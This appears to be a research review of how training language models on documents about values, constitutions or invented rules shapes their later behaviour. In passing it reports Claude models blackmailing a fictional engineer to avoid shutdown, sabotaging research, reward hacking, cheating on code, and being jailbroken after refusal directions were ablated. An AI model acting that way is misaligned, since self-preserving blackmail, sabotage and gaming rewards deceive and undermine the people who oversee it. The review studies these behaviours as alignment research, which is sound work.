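No developer can demonstrate every situation an assistant will meet, so midtraining would be especially useful if it taught rules that the later examples don't cover. Baines and colleagues tested this with the seven Charter rules that can decide which crew gets a voyage. They fine-tuned models on examples that always followed the Charter but used only five of those rules. The models learned those five almost perfectly, whether or not they had been midtrained on Charter documents. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time with that midtraining and 19% without it. For Gemma 3 27B, the rates were 37% and 26%.

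Part of that gain came from worked examples inside the documents. About half of the documents applied the rules to a specific case, and the rest only described the practice. When the researchers replaced worked examples of the two missing rules with descriptions, the gain on those rules shrank. In a separate test with ambiguous fine-tuning, descriptions alone had some effect, but worked examples accounted for much of the increase. The smaller Gemma 3 12B chose the Charter crew 22% of the time after unrelated text, 37% after documents without worked examples and 65% after the usual documents.

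A second setting used Python 4, an invented version of Python. Documents described eight odd features, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of them, such as ending every line with two semicolons. Before fine-tuning, GLM-4.5-Air used the other four features in 75% of the problems that called for them. The share fell to 68% after 256 examples and 50% after 1,024. The example programs avoided those features, much as the fine-tuning text in the grammar experiments by Luo and colleagues avoided some of the grammar's rules.

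Reinforcement learning (RL) also weakened the Charter effect. The researchers copied the weight changes from midtraining into a post-trained Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the Charter documents made a difference of 34 percentage points according to the paper's text, or 20 according to its full results. After RL without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points, and the model favoured Coin with or without training on the documents. When the model reasoned in writing, it often used the Charter's ideas to rule out crews, and sometimes quoted phrases from the midtraining documents, but still chose the Coin crew.

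In the Python setting, by contrast, a reasoning model first trained on examples increasingly used features that those examples didn't show as RL went on. The rate levelled off at about 20%, compared with over 70% for features that the examples did show.

Most of these results come from single training runs in invented worlds, after much lighter post-training than a commercial model receives. Baines and colleagues add that leading companies may have better methods than the public ones they used.

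### Reflections from the start of pretraining

Midtraining comes after the model has learned most of what it knows about how people and machines behave. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) started earlier, inserting short first-person comments called reflections into about 10% of the pretraining documents. Another model wrote each reflection by judging the preceding text against a constitution, a written statement of the values the assistant should have. For example, a reflection after a passage promoting a fraud might object to deceiving people.

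Half of the annotated text was harmful and half was harmless, so that the model would not link the commenting character only with harmful material. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and added about 0.55% to the training text. Each one followed the marker that would later open the assistant's turn in conversation. The aim was to give the model one well-defined character to use as the assistant, instead of one assembled from many speakers during post-training, as the persona selection model describes.

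The researchers trained five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens:

- an ordinary version with no reflections
- a filtered version that never trained on predicting the harmful documents
- an early version with reflections throughout pretraining
- a late version with the same reflections only in midtraining
- a combined version with the reflections at both stages

All five then trained on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant's responses also included reflections based on the constitution.

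The early and combined versions followed the constitution best. They also chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, such as whether an AI should hide fabricated results to keep a life-saving drug available. When the researchers ranked values by the choices each model made, truthfulness and justice ranked highest for these two versions, while learning and creativity ranked highest for the other three, including the filtered version.

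Filtering out harmful text did not produce the same benefits as adding reflections early. The filtered version chose risky options more often than the version with early reflections, and it was easier to jailbreak than any version with reflections. Filtering limits what a model learns about harm, but it gives the model no examples of how an assistant should respond to harmful text.

Experiments with smaller models also suggest that the harmful text was useful. When the researchers kept the reflections but stopped training the model to predict the harmful documents around them, it followed the constitution barely better than an ordinary model. Third-person reflections and plain summaries did no better. Commenting on only the harmful or only the harmless documents also weakened the results.

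### Early and late reflections

The advantage of starting early grew with scale. On the risky dilemmas, the early version beat the late one by about 4 percentage points with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, and by 19 points with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. On the harder constitution questions, the gap grew from about 7 points to 14. At the larger scale, the early version also beat the ordinary one by 18 points on the dilemmas, so adding reflections late did not improve results there. Two scales are too few to establish a trend, and both model size and training length changed between them.

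By contrast, all the versions with reflections resisted jailbreaks better than those without, and late reflections worked as well as early ones or slightly better. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to reflections strengthens the refusals that post-training teaches.

Refusals were also easier to remove than values. When the researchers deleted the direction in the model's activations that drives refusal, every version became easy to jailbreak, but the early and combined versions kept their lead on the constitution questions and dilemmas. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples also raised the success rate of one set of jailbreaks, from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and worsened the choices on the value tests in all versions, but the early versions stayed ahead. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples prevented most of the damage.

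Early reflections reduced risky choices on the dilemmas when the post-training responses were in the same style, but much of this advantage disappeared when the researchers used ordinary responses. Minder and colleagues call the link between the assistant and the character from pretraining "persona binding". To test whether values carried over, they removed every conversation that cited certain articles of the constitution from the post-training data. The model trained on early reflections still cited those articles 21% as often as it did after full post-training, while the model without them never did.

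The dilemma results compare the probabilities a model gives to two fixed answers, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. The results therefore show which answer the model prefers, but not how it would act as an agent. Minder and colleagues also did no reinforcement learning, and they consider it an open problem whether persona binding would survive it.

### Documents about an assistant's principles

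Some developers have also had success with late documents, mainly ones that explain what an assistant should value and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this work at Anthropic. In earlier tests, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats where the model had no tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what pretraining text suggests an AI would do. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged a research project more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

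The researchers then trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. The stories include the characters' decisions and their reasons for them, and none specifically addresses blackmail. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, a smaller Claude model kept its improvement through RL that rewarded harmless behaviour.

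Training on conversations can also work very well. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, on average, in three tests that tempted it to do so. Training it on about 30 million tokens of examples in which an assistant resists similar temptations lowered this only to 15%. When the responses included more ethical reasoning, this fell to about 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma brought the rate close to zero. These results support teaching reasons along with actions, but they don't show that this teaching has to come before post-training. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its RL tasks encouraged this.

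Chloe Li and colleagues (2026) tested training models on documents about a model specification, a developer's account of how its models should behave, before fine-tuning them on good examples. According to Baines and colleagues, who repeated parts of the work, fine-tuning on good examples alone lowered the rate of misaligned actions by Qwen2.5-32B from 68% to 48%, while training on the documents first lowered it to 5%. For Qwen3-32B, good examples alone lowered the rate from 54% to 14%, and adding the documents lowered it to 7%. When Baines and colleagues measured the released models themselves, the rates with documents were 3% for Qwen2.5-32B and 11% for Qwen3-32B, so the documents helped the first model a great deal and the second only slightly.

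Conflicting examples weakened this benefit too. When 2% of the fine-tuning responses broke the specification, the misalignment rate in a retrained Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% without the documents. When 20% of the responses broke it, the rate with the documents reached 67%, about the same as before any of this training.

Another of Li's experiments combined examples of an assistant that likes cream cheese with documents that give a reason, either that it is affordable or that it is American. If the documents shape what the model learns from the examples, the two together should change its broader preferences by more than the sum of their separate effects. For a preference *T*, such as favouring American things, the extra effect is

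T(both) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Baines and colleagues calculated this for both reasons in each of six models. It was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. In Llama it was 0.16 for the American reason and −0.04 for affordability. In some models, the documents changed preferences about as much without the examples as with them.

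Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026) tested midtraining on constitution documents. Baines and colleagues report that this training helped in several settings but had less effect when the model had to resist pressure or faced conflicts after fine-tuning.

Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar attempt with Gemini 3 Flash. Midtraining improved results on most of the four safety tests, often adding to the benefit of fine-tuning on conversations. But the team spent many weeks without a positive result, and early attempts often damaged the model's general abilities. The models learned to name the desired traits before reliably showing them in conversation. The team had more success with documents that explained why a character acted as it did and how to weigh one trait against another.

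The benefit can also disappear quickly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associate AI systems with concern for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content, though the documents provided 27 times as many tokens to learn from. The advantage was gone after instruction training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

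### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once. The table sets out the main ones.

| Study | Model | Added text | Later training | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Similar to o4-mini | Stories about AI choices, added late | Reasoning RL, no safety training | No consistent difference on chat or agent tests |
| Baines and colleagues | 12 to 110 billion parameters | Charter or Coin documents, added late | Instruction training, then task examples | Strong with ambiguous examples, weak with conflicting ones |
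| Minder and colleagues | Up to 3 billion parameters | Reflections, early or late | Conversations in a matching style | Fewer risky choices only with an early start |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude models | Constitution documents and stories, added late | Chat examples, then RL for harmlessness | Less blackmail, with gains that lasted through RL |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Flash | Documents about traits, added late | Conversations showing the traits | Better on most safety tests |
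| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 8 billion parameters | Documents about compassion, added late | Unrelated instruction training | Advantage lost after 5,000 examples |

Model size explains little about when midtraining works. The Charter documents had no effect on a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, so very small models may not benefit. Above that size, there is no clear pattern. O'Brien and colleagues' method worked at one size but not reliably at a smaller or a larger one, and the specification documents had very different effects on two Qwen models of the same size.

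Timing probably matters for some behaviours. Minder and colleagues have the best evidence, because their early and late versions learned from the same reflections and differed only in timing. But the Claude experiments show that late documents can also change behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Tice and colleagues found late documents almost as effective as early ones, though on questions that closely resembled the documents. Starting early may therefore strengthen or broaden the effect without being necessary.

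The type of document is another plausible cause. The stories in the OpenAI test show an AI making a choice in a particular scenario. The Anthropic documents describe a whole character and its reasons, which may carry over better to new situations. Google DeepMind reached a similar view by trial and error, but nobody has yet compared the two types on the same model with the same later training. Good explanations were not enough in Jose and Stastny's work, where 200 million tokens of documents presenting reward hacking as useful to developers did not prevent the misalignment that came with it.

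Differences in post-training most likely explain much of the conflict. The clearest successes came when later training encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. The Claude model went through RL for harmlessness, and the Gemini model trained on conversations that showed the desired traits. The early reflections had to match post-training to work. In the OpenAI test, by contrast, RL rewarded only correct solutions, and no safety examples linked the assistant to the AI characters in the stories. The Charter experiments show the dependence on post-training more directly, since changing 2% of the later examples reversed the result.

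Unrelated training doesn't always erase the benefit. It erased the effect of the 3,000 documents about compassion, but the alignment model from Tice and colleagues kept its advantage through a much longer run of unrelated fine-tuning. The effect may have lasted because that model's training included thousands of times as many documents, spread throughout.

The choice of test also makes the studies' results look more different than they are. OpenAI found clear differences on questions close to the stories and few elsewhere. One of those few was on a version of the blackmail scenario that Kutasov and colleagues used, where the aligned stories helped in both studies. The blackmail result may be a poor guide to other behaviour, though, since the same stories made no consistent difference to secret rule-breaking or cheating on code.

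A direct test would train a model on the documents, then apply reinforcement learning (RL) for harmlessness to one copy and RL for correct answers to another. The test would be most informative for models trained on reflections from the start of pretraining, because those models have not yet been through RL.
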